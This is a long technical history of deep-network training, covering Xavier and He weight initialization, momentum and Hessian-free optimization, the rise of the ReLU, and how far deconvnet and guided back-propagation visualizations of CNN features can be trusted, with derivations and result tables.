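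| Softsign, Xavier | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.8 | 68.13 |
| Sigmoid, older rule | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |

Xavier initialization reduced the tanh network's error substantially on only one of the four datasets. On Shapeset-3×2, the error fell from 27.15% to 15.60%, a relative drop of more than 40%. On CIFAR-10 and Small-ImageNet, it fell by two or three percentage points and remained above 50%. On MNIST, it fell by 0.12 points, which is 12 digits out of 10,000 and too few to rule out chance.

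Glorot and Bengio attributed the large effect on Shapeset-3×2 to the difficulty of the task, which causes a lot of saturation during training. The unlimited supply of images probably matters too. A better starting point helps a network fit its training images, but it can't make up for having too few of them. When Glorot and Bengio limited Shapeset to 100,000 images, a five-layer tanh network with Xavier initialization had an error of 50.47%, more than three times its error with unlimited images. CIFAR-10 and Small-ImageNet each had fewer than 100,000 training images, so too little data may have limited the gain on those datasets.

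Changing the activation function worked almost as well as changing the initialization. On Shapeset-3×2, a softsign network under the older rule had a test error of 16.27%, within a percentage point of the tanh network with Xavier initialization. Xavier initialization improved the softsign network by only 0.21 points. Glorot and Bengio thought the softsign's gentler curve made the network less sensitive to its starting weights.

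Glorot and Bengio also compared these networks with one that had been through unsupervised pre-training, and concluded that good signal flow removes "a good part of the discrepancy" between purely supervised networks and pre-trained ones. This was probably the result that mattered most at the time, since it suggested that changing the range of the random initial weights could replace much of a computationally intensive procedure. They found the same improvement in networks whose layers got wider or narrower with depth instead of staying the same width.

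### How far inspection led to the rule

Glorot and Bengio derived their rule without using any measured quantity, and they assumed a linear regime, which excludes saturation from the start. The derivation therefore doesn't fit the common account that they saw saturated units and found a rule to prevent saturation. The saturation curves might even have led them to try smaller weights, because tanh units saturate when their total inputs are too large. The new rule instead makes the weights 1.73 times larger.

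Even so, larger weights changed how the tanh networks saturated. Glorot and Bengio observed that, with Xavier initialization, the activations developed much as they did in softsign networks, where all the layers changed together. The linear calculation does not predict this. They could not explain why the layers saturated one after another under the older rule, so they could not have derived a remedy from that saturation.

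Glorot and Bengio's calculation starts from David Bradley's finding that, just after initialization, back-propagated gradients get smaller from the output layer to the input layer. They credit this finding to his doctoral thesis, which they date to 2009. Bradley had studied networks with linear activations, and Glorot and Bengio began with the same simplification. They then confirmed the effect in tanh networks, but found that it reversed soon after training started.

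Observing that gradients shrink did not by itself lead to a new rule for weights. Bradley (2010) drew a different practical conclusion in the thesis *Learning In Modular Systems*, which Carnegie Mellon University dates to May 2010. Its abstract describes robots built from a chain of separate processing modules. Gradient descent rarely worked through more than three modules, except in convolutional networks. The abstract's remedy, which resembles pre-training, is to first use the data to give each module useful local information and then train all the modules together.

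Half of the rule, the forward condition, matches advice published twelve years earlier. In *Efficient Backprop* (1998), Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues recommended drawing weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n_in, for inputs scaled to a variance of 1. Squaring that standard deviation gives Var[w] = 1/n_in. All the hidden layers in Glorot and Bengio's main experiments had 1,000 units, so between those layers the 1998 advice and Xavier initialization give the same variance.

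The older rule in the experiments also uses 1/√n, but as the limit of a uniform range instead of as the standard deviation, which cuts the variance to a third. Someone may once have confused the two, although Glorot and Bengio say only that the rule was in common use. Either way, much of the improvement in their table comes from correcting a departure from the 1998 advice. They cite *Efficient Backprop* on other points, but report no comparison with its rule for weights.

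The 1998 advice also seems to have worked on much larger networks. In an informal online post, Chintala (2014) described retraining AlexNet with weights initialized according to *Efficient Backprop*. The network reached the published error within 50 epochs, and he could remove the local response normalization layers without hurting performance. He also saw faster training in several other networks of that size. The post is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that practitioners were still neglecting the advice in 2014.

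Glorot and Bengio added the backward condition, an explanation of how a small mismatch compounds over many layers, and measurements of both effects. Their histograms of activations and gradients at initialization narrowed from layer to layer under the older rule and kept their width under the new one. They presented these plots as a check on the theory. But the plots may have prompted the calculation, because papers don't always follow the order of discovery and they also wrote that experiments monitoring activations and gradients drove their whole analysis. The firmest conclusion is that inspecting the network helped locate the problem and confirmed the solution, while the formula came from algebra that was largely available in 1998.

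### Other routes to trainable deep networks

Other researchers achieved similar goals by improving the training procedure. Glorot and Bengio tried a simple version of this, keeping the older initialization rule but setting a separate learning rate for each weight based on estimates of the error's curvature or the gradient's variance. This improved the tanh network on Shapeset-3×2 less than Xavier initialization did, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

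Martens took this approach much further in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010). He argued that deep networks are hard to train because the error surface contains long, narrow valleys, where gradient descent bounces between the steep walls or creeps along the nearly flat floor. Newton's method avoids this by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature. It also deals with vanishing gradients, because the curvature in the affected directions shrinks along with the gradient and their ratio remains usable.

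The Hessian, the matrix that holds these curvatures, is far too large to compute for a network with millions of weights. Martens's method avoids building it by using conjugate gradient, an algorithm that can find a good step using only products of the matrix with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Martens used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian and gave consistently better steps.

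He tested the method on autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. One of them, with eleven hidden layers, compressed 784-pixel images of curves to 6 numbers and then reconstructed them. Without pre-training, its error on the training images was 0.11, compared with 0.74 for a pre-trained network.

Martens still had to choose starting weights. He tried several random schemes and preferred those that avoided saturation. The best was his own sparse initialization, which gives each unit only 15 non-zero incoming weights, however large the layer below. *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (Sutskever, Martens and colleagues, 2013) reports that these weights have a standard deviation of 1 for sigmoid units and 0.25 for tanh units. The variances of a tanh unit's 15 weights therefore add up to 15 × 0.0625, or about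 0.94, so Martens had found by trial and error nearly the sum of 1 that the forward condition requires.

Sutskever and colleagues then showed that even the sophisticated optimizer was mostly unnecessary. They combined sparse initialization with momentum, a much older technique in which each step includes a fraction μ of the previous one:

v ← μv − εg, then θ ← θ + v

If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow. With μ = 0.99, they become up to 100 times larger than in plain gradient descent, which speeds up progress along the floor of a valley. Sutskever and colleagues raised μ gradually during training and usually got the best results from Nesterov's variant, which first moves the weights by the previous velocity and computes the gradient there.

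They also report a result by Chapelle and Erhan, who in 2011 had trained tanh autoencoders with Xavier initialization and plain gradient descent. The table compares squared errors on the training images:

| Method | Curves | MNIST | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning (Martens) | 0.74 | 2.31 | – |
| Hessian-free, sparse initialization (Martens) | 0.11 | 1.40 | 12.9 |
| Plain gradient descent, Xavier initialization (Chapelle and Erhan) | 0.16 | 0.9 | – |
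| Plain gradient descent, sparse initialization (Sutskever and colleagues) | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| Nesterov momentum, sparse initialization (Sutskever and colleagues) | 0.074 | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Improved Hessian-free (Sutskever and colleagues) | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Martens's Hessian-free results include a penalty on large weights, and Chapelle and Erhan made more than twice as many updates as Sutskever and colleagues. Even so, plain gradient descent with Xavier initialization had a far lower training error than pre-training on both tasks with figures for each. Adding momentum closed most of the remaining gap to the best second-order method.

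Neither careful initialization nor momentum was enough alone. When Sutskever and colleagues halved the sparse initial weights, the training error on one autoencoder rose from 0.074 to 16, even with momentum. Doubling the weights raised the error only to 0.083. Weights that were too small were therefore much worse than weights that were too large, and the older rule that Glorot and Bengio replaced also made them too small. Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor initialization.

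Researchers would therefore probably have found suitable weights within a few years even without Glorot and Bengio's measurements. The work of Sutskever and colleagues is not independent support for this, because they cited the 2010 paper as evidence that deep networks were easier to train than most people believed. But Martens published in the same year as Glorot and Bengio, and he argued from curvature and experiments without reporting any measurements of activations.

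Some of the progress in 2010 owed little to either line of work. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports an MNIST error of 0.35% from ordinary back-propagation in large fully connected networks, which the researchers trained on graphics cards with deformed copies of the digits. Glorot and Bengio's best MNIST error was 1.64%. They were comparing starting weights, not trying to set a record, but on this dataset more computation and more varied images reduced the error by roughly ten times as much as the new rule did.

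## He initialization: correcting the calculation for rectified units

Xavier initialization approximates each unit as a straight line through 0. This is reasonable for tanh, but rectified units bend exactly at 0. By 2014, the leading image classifiers used rectified units in networks of about twenty layers. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) redid the calculation for these units and found that the weights need twice the variance.

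### Why rectifiers replaced tanh

Glorot et al. argued for the ReLU in 2011 partly on biological grounds. They cited estimates that only 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at once, whereas every unit in a sigmoid network with small starting weights outputs about half its maximum. A rectified unit outputs exactly 0 for any negative input, so about half the hidden units are off when training starts.

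During backpropagation, the ReLU slopes along a path of active units multiply to 1 at any depth, whereas the slopes across five sigmoid layers multiply to at most about 0.001. Large positive inputs do not saturate a ReLU, but an inactive unit passes back no gradient.

Glorot et al. worried that this "hard saturation at 0" might block learning. They tested the softplus, log(1 + e^x), a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope never reaches 0. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, the softplus network had a test error of 17.68% and the ReLU network 16.40%. The error fell steadily as they sharpened the softplus to be more like the ReLU. They suggested that zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer remain active, so that the gradient can pass through them.

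They also compared the ReLU with tanh, with and without unsupervised pre-training. These are the test errors in per cent:

| Activation function and training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP (distorted characters) | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, pre-trained | 1.20 | 49.96 | 32.86 | 16.46 |
| ReLU, not pre-trained | 1.43 | 50.86 | 32.64 | 16.40 |
| Tanh, pre-trained | 1.16 | 50.79 | 35.89 | 17.66 |
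| Tanh, not pre-trained | 1.57 | 52.62 | 36.46 | 19.29 |

Pre-training improved tanh networks on all four datasets. It made almost no difference to ReLU networks on the two largest, NISTP and NORB, where ReLU networks without pre-training also beat pre-trained tanh networks. The ReLU therefore removed much of the remaining reason to pre-train when labelled data were plentiful.

AlexNet brought the ReLU to large-scale image recognition a year later. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 AlexNet paper, gives faster training as the reason for using "non-saturating neurons". Neither project needed a new rule for the starting weights. The networks of Glorot et al. had only two or three hidden layers and AlexNet had eight layers of weights, too few for a moderate error in each layer to compound into a large one.

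### Deriving the rule

Write s_l for the total input to a unit in layer l, x_l for one of the n_l activations that feed it, and w_l for a weight. The weights have mean 0 and are independent of the activations, and the biases are 0. The variance of the total input is then

Var[s_l] = n_l Var[w_l] E[x_l²]

where E[x_l²] is the mean of the squared activation. In the Xavier derivation, the activations have mean 0, so their mean square equals their variance. A rectified unit never outputs a negative number, so its mean is above 0 and the two quantities differ.

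The mean square is easy to find. Because the weights are symmetric around 0, the total input in the layer below, s_(l−1), is symmetric too. Half of the time it is negative and the unit outputs 0. The other half of the time, the unit passes it on unchanged. The mean square of the output is therefore half that of the input:

E[x_l²] = ½ Var[s_(l−1)]

Substituting this into the first equation gives

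Var[s_l] = ½ n_l Var[w_l] Var[s_(l−1)]

The signal keeps its size from layer to layer if ½ n_l Var[w_l] = 1, so the weights need a variance of

Var[w_l] = 2/n_l

He initialization gives the starting weights in layer l a standard deviation of √(2/n_l). In a convolutional layer, n_l is the number of weights in one filter. For example, a 3 by 3 filter that reads 64 feature maps has 576 weights, which should start with a standard deviation of √(2/576), or about 0.059.

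The rule uses the mean square of the activation, not its variance, because the next layer multiplies its weights by the whole activation, including the mean. If the total input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU's output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Adding the squared mean, 0.16, to the variance gives the required 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the variance would choose a weight variance of about 3/n, and the signal's standard deviation would grow more than 400-fold over 30 layers. Kumar derived the same 2/n from the output's mean and variance.

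The backward calculation also produces a factor of ½, but for a different reason. The gradient passes only through active units, which are half of the total, so each layer halves the gradient's variance. The backward condition is ½ n̂_l Var[w_l] = 1, where n̂_l is the filter's area multiplied by the number of filters in the layer. He and colleagues showed that either condition is enough on its own because, as with Xavier weights, the mismatch in the other direction does not compound with depth.

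The first layer does not need the factor of two, because its input image has not passed through a ReLU. He and colleagues used the same rule there for simplicity, since an extra factor of two in a single layer does not compound.

He et al. did not follow the rule in the last three layers. The rule preserves the scale of the input, so pixel values between −128 and 128 can produce signals large enough to make the softmax overflow. They therefore initialized the weights of these layers with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the rule would have given √(2/4,096), or about 0.022.

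### Two worked examples

Suppose a rectifier network starts with Xavier weights and all its layers have the same width n, so the weights have variance 1/n. Each layer then halves the mean square of the signal and multiplies its standard deviation by 1/√2, or about 0.71. After 22 layers, the standard deviation is 1/2,048 of its original size, and after 30 layers it is 1/32,768.

The second example concerns VGG, a family of networks from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built almost entirely from 3 by 3 filters. He and colleagues examined VGG's model B, which has ten convolutional layers. They compared a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, the value AlexNet had used, with the value from their backward condition:

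| Filters in the layer | Layers between the 2nd and the 10th | Standard deviation under the rule | Shrinkage per layer with 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.059 | 5.9 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.042 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.029 | 2.9 |
| 512 | 4 | 0.021 | 2.1 |

The factors for all nine layers multiply to 5.9 × 4.2² × 2.9² × 2.1⁴, or about 17,000, so the gradient that reaches the second layer is smaller by that factor than it would be under the rule. A constant of 0.01 is worst in the narrow layers, because a sum over fewer weights requires larger weights to keep the signal from shrinking.

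Simonyan and Zisserman wrote that their random weights had a variance of 10⁻², which would mean a standard deviation of 0.1. With that value, each factor in the calculation would be ten times larger, and the gradient would grow about 60,000-fold instead of shrinking. He and colleagues evidently took 10⁻² to be the standard deviation. They were probably right, because they also saw networks stall with a standard deviation of 0.01 in their own experiments.

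### What happened at 14, 22 and 30 layers

He and colleagues trained ReLU networks on ImageNet with both rules. For the Xavier rule, they used only its forward condition, with a variance of 1/n. The errors in this table are top-1 errors, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong:

| Network | Xavier weights | He weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 layers | 33.90% error | 33.82% error |
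| 22 layers | Learns | Learns, and starts improving earlier |
| 30 layers | Stalls | Learns, 38.56% error |

With 14 layers, the difference is 0.08 percentage points, or about 40 of the 50,000 validation images. He and colleagues did not claim that either rule gave better accuracy. In the 22-layer network, He initialization saved some time at the start of training. The choice of rule determined whether the network learned at all only in the 30-layer network, which did not learn with Xavier weights even when trained for more epochs.

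The calculation explains why deeper networks suffer more from Xavier weights, but it does not show at what depth training should fail. Kumar estimated that the activations entering the 22nd layer have a variance of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and called it surprising that the 22-layer network learned. That network also differed from the 30-layer one in more than depth. It was a large model with mostly 3 by 3 filters, while the 30-layer network was the small 14-layer model with sixteen extra layers of 2 by 2 filters.

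Weight decay, a common technique to prevent overfitting, may explain why the stall was permanent. It pulls every weight slightly towards 0 at each update. When the gradient from the training error is tiny, weight decay causes almost all of the change in the weights. At the settings He and colleagues give for their large networks, it would shrink the weights by more than a third in the first epoch. If the 30-layer network had similar settings, training it for longer would have weakened its signal further.

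In 2015, He initialization enabled a 30-layer network to learn, but its top-1 error of 38.56% was nearly five percentage points higher than that of the 14-layer network from which He and colleagues had built it. Adding three to nine layers to their 22-layer model hinted at the same problem, with higher training and test errors over the first 20 epochs. The higher training error suggests that overfitting was not the cause, because overfitting lowers the error on the training images. He and colleagues suggested that they might be adding depth in the wrong way, and residual networks later solved the problem by changing how the layers connect.

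### VGG's staged training

Simonyan and Zisserman had worked around the problem of stalled training a year earlier. They first trained an 11-layer network, model A, which was shallow enough to learn from random weights. To train a deeper network, they copied the first four convolutional layers and the last three fully connected layers from model A and initialized only the layers in between randomly. They kept the copied layers at the normal learning rate so that they could keep changing. This resembles pre-training, except that the shallow network learned from labelled images.

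The calculations by He and colleagues fit this experience. In model A, a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 700 between the eighth convolutional layer and the second, compared with 17,000 in model B. Across these examples, networks learned when the gradient shrank by factors of about 700 and 2,000, and had trouble when it shrank by factors of about 17,000 and 33,000. This order matches the theory's prediction, but the networks differ in too many ways to establish a threshold.

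VGG can be trained in a single run without an initialization rule made specifically for the ReLU, although Mishkin and Matas (2015), in *all you need is a good init*, describe it as trainable this way with such a rule. Simonyan and Zisserman report that, after submitting their paper, they found they could train their networks without the staged procedure by using Glorot and Bengio's random (Xavier) initialization. Their deepest network had 19 layers, over which Xavier weights shrink the signal by a factor of only about 700.

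The older rule was therefore enough to replace VGG's workaround, even though its derivation does not hold for rectified units. It makes the weights too small by a factor of 1.4 in each layer, while a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 makes them too small by a factor of up to 5.9. Most of the practical benefit came from scaling the weights to the size of the layer, which Le Cun and colleagues had recommended in 1998. The additional factor of two in the variance became essential only in networks deeper than those that won competitions in 2014.

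### Where the 4.94% came from

The paper by He and colleagues is best known for a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set, compared with 6.66% for GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 competition, and a reported 5.1% for humans. The human figure came from one trained person who labelled 1,500 images. A sample of that size has a standard error of nearly 0.6 percentage points, so the difference of 0.16 points does not establish that the network was better, even at this task.

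Accounts of this result sometimes credit the initialization, but the paper also introduced a new activation function, the parametric ReLU or PReLU:

F(s) = s for s > 0, and F(s) = a·s for s ≤ 0

The slope a starts at 0.25, and training adjusts it together with the weights. With a = 0, the function is the ordinary ReLU. An earlier version, the leaky ReLU, used a small fixed slope such as 0.01 and had made little difference to accuracy. The PReLU lets some signal through on the negative side, so its starting weights should be slightly smaller:

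Var[w] = 2 / ((1 + a²) n)

This formula gives the He rule for a = 0 and the forward Xavier condition, 1/n, for a = 1, where the function is a straight line.

In the 14-layer network, changing from ReLU to PReLU reduced the top-1 error from 33.82% to 32.64%. This improvement is about fifteen times the difference in error between the two initialization rules in the same network. A version with one shared slope per layer reached 32.71% with only 13 additional parameters.

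The next table traces the top-5 error from the best published result of a single VGG network to the headline figure:

| Network | Top-5 error (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 7.1 | – |
| Model A of He and colleagues: 19 layers, ReLU | 6.51 | −0.59 |
| Model A with PReLU | 6.28 | −0.23 |
| Model B: 22 layers, PReLU | 6.27 | −0.01 |
| Model C: 22 wider layers, PReLU | 5.71 | −0.56 |
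| Six networks combined | 4.94 | −0.77 |

The last figure comes from the test set and the others from validation images, so the final step is approximate. The two largest identifiable gains came from combining networks and from making the layers wider, which more than doubled the computation. The three extra layers in model B contributed almost nothing.

Initialization could have contributed to the first step, from 7.1% to 6.51%. He and colleagues believed this gain came mainly from training the whole network from the start, without first training a shallower one. They thought layers copied from the shallower network might lead gradient descent to a poorer solution. However, they don't report training the same network both ways to compare the results.

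At this step, He and colleagues also pooled the last feature maps at several resolutions, rearranged some of the layers, and resized each image at random throughout training, so that the network saw objects at many scales. Simonyan and Zisserman had resized images this way only in a final phase of fine-tuning, and even that reduced the top-5 error of their 19-layer network from 8.7% to 8.0% in one comparison.

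In earlier experiments with less variation in scale, model A performed about as well as a copy of VGG-19 that He and colleagues had trained with the same pooling and initialization, so the rearrangement probably did not cause the 0.59-point difference. The remaining possible causes are training in a single run, the greater variation in scale and the pooling, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed. Even if training in a single run accounts for the whole difference, Xavier weights would probably have made single-run training possible too, since they worked for VGG and for the 22-layer network.

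Researchers kept using the initialization rule after the record was broken. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites He and colleagues when it notes that state-of-the-art networks still relied on carefully designed starting weights.

### How much of this was inspection

He and colleagues could see that training had stalled without looking inside the network, because the error did not fall. They then derived the remedy from the shape of the ReLU, without using any measurements. When they monitored the gradients of the stalled 30-layer network, they found that the gradients were vanishing. This helped identify the cause, because an error curve can stay flat for other reasons, such as an unsuitable learning rate.

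Weight decay adds its own term to the gradient, so the total gradient does not vanish even when the training error contributes nothing. He and colleagues therefore recommended testing whether weight decay alone accounts for the changes in the gradient. They did not publish plots of these measurements.

He and colleagues also inspected the slopes that the PReLU had learned. In the first layer of the 14-layer network, the average slope was about 0.6, so this layer preserved much of the negative signal. The slopes were generally smaller in deeper layers. They inferred that early layers keep more information, while later ones discriminate more sharply between classes. They report no design changes based on this observation.

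Sussillo and Abbott (2014) also derived the factor of two by calculation, at about the same time, in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*. They analyzed how the length of the gradient vector changes as it passes back through layers of random weights. Each layer multiplies the length by a random factor, so its logarithm takes a random walk. For wide layers of N rectified units, this walk drifts neither up nor down when the weights have a standard deviation of √2/√N, which is He initialization. For layers of 100 units, the numerator is slightly larger, 1.43 instead of 1.41.

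Sussillo and Abbott also calculated how far a single network can stray from the average. The variance of the walk grows in proportion to depth and shrinks as the layers get wider. By their formula, the gradient in a network with 30 layers of 100 units typically changes in length by a factor of about two, far less than the factor of 33,000 that Xavier weights would produce. They confirmed their predictions by simulating random networks with 200 layers, and then trained deep networks on handwritten digits and speech.

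A second group arrived at the same factor independently, so the correction for rectified units probably did not depend on anything that He and colleagues saw inside their networks. The earlier measurements may still have helped indirectly. He and colleagues state that their derivation mainly follows that of Glorot and Bengio, who had used histograms of activations and gradients to show that variance was useful to track from layer to layer.

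## How the deconvolutional visualization works and how far it can be trusted

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see the patterns that individual parts of a convolutional network detect, which variance calculations cannot show. They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which projects a chosen activation back to the pixels that caused it. Zeiler and colleagues had introduced deconvnets in 2011 as a way to learn features without labels. In the 2013 work, the deconvnet did no learning and reused the filters of a trained classifier.

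### Projecting an activation back to pixels

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass. At each pooling layer, the program records the switches, which are the positions of the largest values in the pooling regions. Pooling keeps the values and discards their positions, so this record is needed to reverse it even approximately. The researcher then picks one activation and sets every other activation in its layer to 0. Three steps carry the signal down to the layer below:

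1. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the pooling region with zeros.
2. Rectify: replace negative values with 0. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the network's feature maps are never negative, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either.
3. Filter: send each value back through the weights of the filter, to the positions that the filter had read. In practice, this means flipping the filter vertically and horizontally and convolving as usual.

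The deconvnet repeats these steps until it reaches the pixels.

A tiny example uses the common kind of pooling that Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, describe, with 2 by 2 regions and a stride of 2. (Zeiler and Fergus used overlapping 3 by 3 regions.) The image has 5 by 5 pixels, and the only filter is 2 by 2, with the weights 1 and −1 in both rows. It responds where the image is bright on the left and dark on the right. Suppose that filtering and rectifying the image gives the 4 by 4 feature map in the second column of this table:

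| Row | Feature map | After unpooling | Projected pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 5 0 1 | 0 5 0 0 | 0 5 −5 0 0 |
| 3 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 −5 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 0 0 0 0 |

Pooling keeps 5 and 2 from the upper half of the map and 3 and 4 from the lower half. To visualize the 5, we set the other three to 0. The switch for the 5 records that it came from row 2, column 2, so unpooling puts it back there. Rectifying changes nothing because no value is negative. Filtering multiplies the four weights by 5 and writes the results onto the four pixels the filter had covered. The resulting image is a bright stripe beside a dark one.

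With a single layer, the projection is a copy of the filter, and the input image determines only its position and strength. The image matters much more in higher layers, where one activation sends signals to many positions in many feature maps. The switches determine where each signal lands, and so how the small stripes and spots fit together. The first pooling layer in Zeiler and Fergus's network produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 values, so it has 290,400 switches. This is almost twice the number of values in the colour image, although a single activation uses only the switches beneath it. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that each projection resembles a small piece of the original image because the switches depend on that image.

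Switches can carry a lot of information about an image. In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues trained a second network to rebuild images from the switch positions alone. With the largest network they tried, the typical error was 0.07 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even though the filters that had produced the switches were random. A deconvnet recovers less because it hasn't learned to decode switches as their second network had. But a recognizable picture is still not enough to show that the network being visualized has learned anything.

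### What Zeiler and Fergus saw in each layer

Each projection is specific to one image, so Zeiler and Fergus showed nine for every feature map, using the nine validation images that activated it most strongly. The similarities among the nine projections suggest what the feature map detects, and the differences suggest how much the pattern can vary. Next to each projection they printed the matching patch of the original photograph. One set of patches from layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background.

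The patterns became more complex from layer to layer:

- Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours.
- Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text.
- Layer 4 was more specific to particular classes, with feature maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs.
- Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

Zeiler and Fergus also made projections at several points during training. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper ones developed only after 40 to 50, which the researchers took as a reason to train networks until they had fully converged.

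The image patches alone would have supported much of this. They are the ones that activated the feature map most strongly in a forward pass, so nine patches of dogs' faces suggest a dog-face detector even without a deconvnet. The projections help most when the patches are ambiguous, as with the grass. Even then, the nine strongest examples from 50,000 validation images reveal little about what activates the feature map moderately.

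### The occlusion test

To check their visualizations, Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph with a grey square. They moved the square across the photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class, the network's most probable label and the total activation of the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced that map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projections show the image structure that stimulates a feature map, and that the result validated their other visualizations.

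The test is useful evidence because it uses only forward passes and so does not depend on the deconvnet. But the paper presents results for only three photographs, all at layer 5. The test also confirms only where the important region is, not whether the projection shows its contents correctly, so a plain crop of the photograph would pass too.

The other two photographs also show that the pattern that most strongly activates a feature map can differ from what the classifier relies on. In one, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on a car, but the class probability depended most on a wheel. In the other, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to a dog. Even an accurate visualization of a single feature map therefore does not explain the network's decision.

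### Three ways back through a ReLU

A more standard way to relate an activation to pixels is to compute its gradient, the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for class scores and called the result a saliency map. Each pixel's brightness in the map showed the magnitude of its derivative. The maps contained enough information about where objects were for Simonyan and colleagues to locate them in ImageNet photographs with a top-5 error of 46.4%, although the network had learned only from class labels. The winner of that year's competition, which had fuller supervision, had an error of 29.9%.

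Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet is almost the same computation as back-propagation. Both methods send signals back through convolutional layers with the same flipped filters and through max pooling with the same switches. They differ only at the ReLU, where back-propagation passes the gradient if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes the signal if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the forward input.

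Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in a method they called guided back-propagation. The table shows what each method passes on in the four possible cases:

| Forward input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
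| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the unit was active and reduced the activation under study, but the deconvnet and guided back-propagation discard this negative influence. In the third row, the unit was off and had no influence, yet the deconvnet passes the signal through it. The gradient measures how much the activation would change if a pixel changed slightly. The other two methods produce clearer pictures, but their values have no such precise meaning.

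Springenberg and colleagues needed their method because their network had no pooling and therefore no switches. The deconvnet produced no sharp, recognizable structure from the network's higher layers, whereas guided back-propagation did. They then replaced strides with 2 by 2 max pooling in the trained network to obtain switches. Guided back-propagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also compared the methods on a version of AlexNet trained with pooling. Guided back-propagation again gave cleaner pictures.

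They explained that visualizing the higher layers requires an input image because each high-level feature map responds to many different patterns, and no single picture represents them all. A low-level feature map responds to roughly one pattern, so a deconvnet can draw it without switches.

### Do the pictures depend on the chosen unit?

Clean pictures can still mislead. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) pointed out that a deconvnet receives information about a unit both directly, from the activation the researcher chooses, and indirectly, from the switches set by an image chosen to excite the unit. If the picture describes the unit, choosing a different unit for the same image should change the picture.

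Mahendran and Vedaldi used AlexNet to test how much the visualization depends on the chosen unit. Keeping the information from one forward pass fixed, they projected the most active unit, then a randomly chosen unit, and then a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly when the units came from the output layer instead of the last pooling layer. They tested the deconvnet, the gradient and a hybrid similar to guided back-propagation, and concluded that all three are poor direct descriptions of individual units, especially deep ones.

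Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why this might happen. They studied the same two methods from Zeiler and Fergus and from Springenberg and colleagues, along with the plain gradient, and projected class scores instead of feature maps. Their analysis starts with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with many random filters. If y is the patch of the image at one filter position, guided back-propagation draws there something proportional to

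Σ_i max(V_i, 0) · w_i · [w_i · y > 0]

Here w_i is the i-th filter, V_i is the random weight that connects its output to the class score, and the bracket is 1 if the filter's unit is active and 0 otherwise. A unit is active only if its filter points at least partly in the direction of y. In a sum of many such filters, the components in other directions cancel, leaving a vector in the direction of y. The method therefore redraws the patch, and the redrawn patches together approximate the image, whichever class score the researcher started from.

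Redrawing the image requires both rules at the ReLU. The gradient keeps negative values of V_i, so the filters cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet drops the bracket, so inactive filters cancel the active ones, which also leaves noise. However, max pooling largely restores the bracket's effect, because the largest value in a pooling region usually comes from an active unit. A deconvnet with switches can therefore redraw the image too, although less exactly.

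Nie and colleagues confirmed each step with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided back-propagation produced a recognizable cat. When they added max pooling, the deconvnet also produced one. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise, because recovering a whole image takes far more random filters than recovering a small patch.

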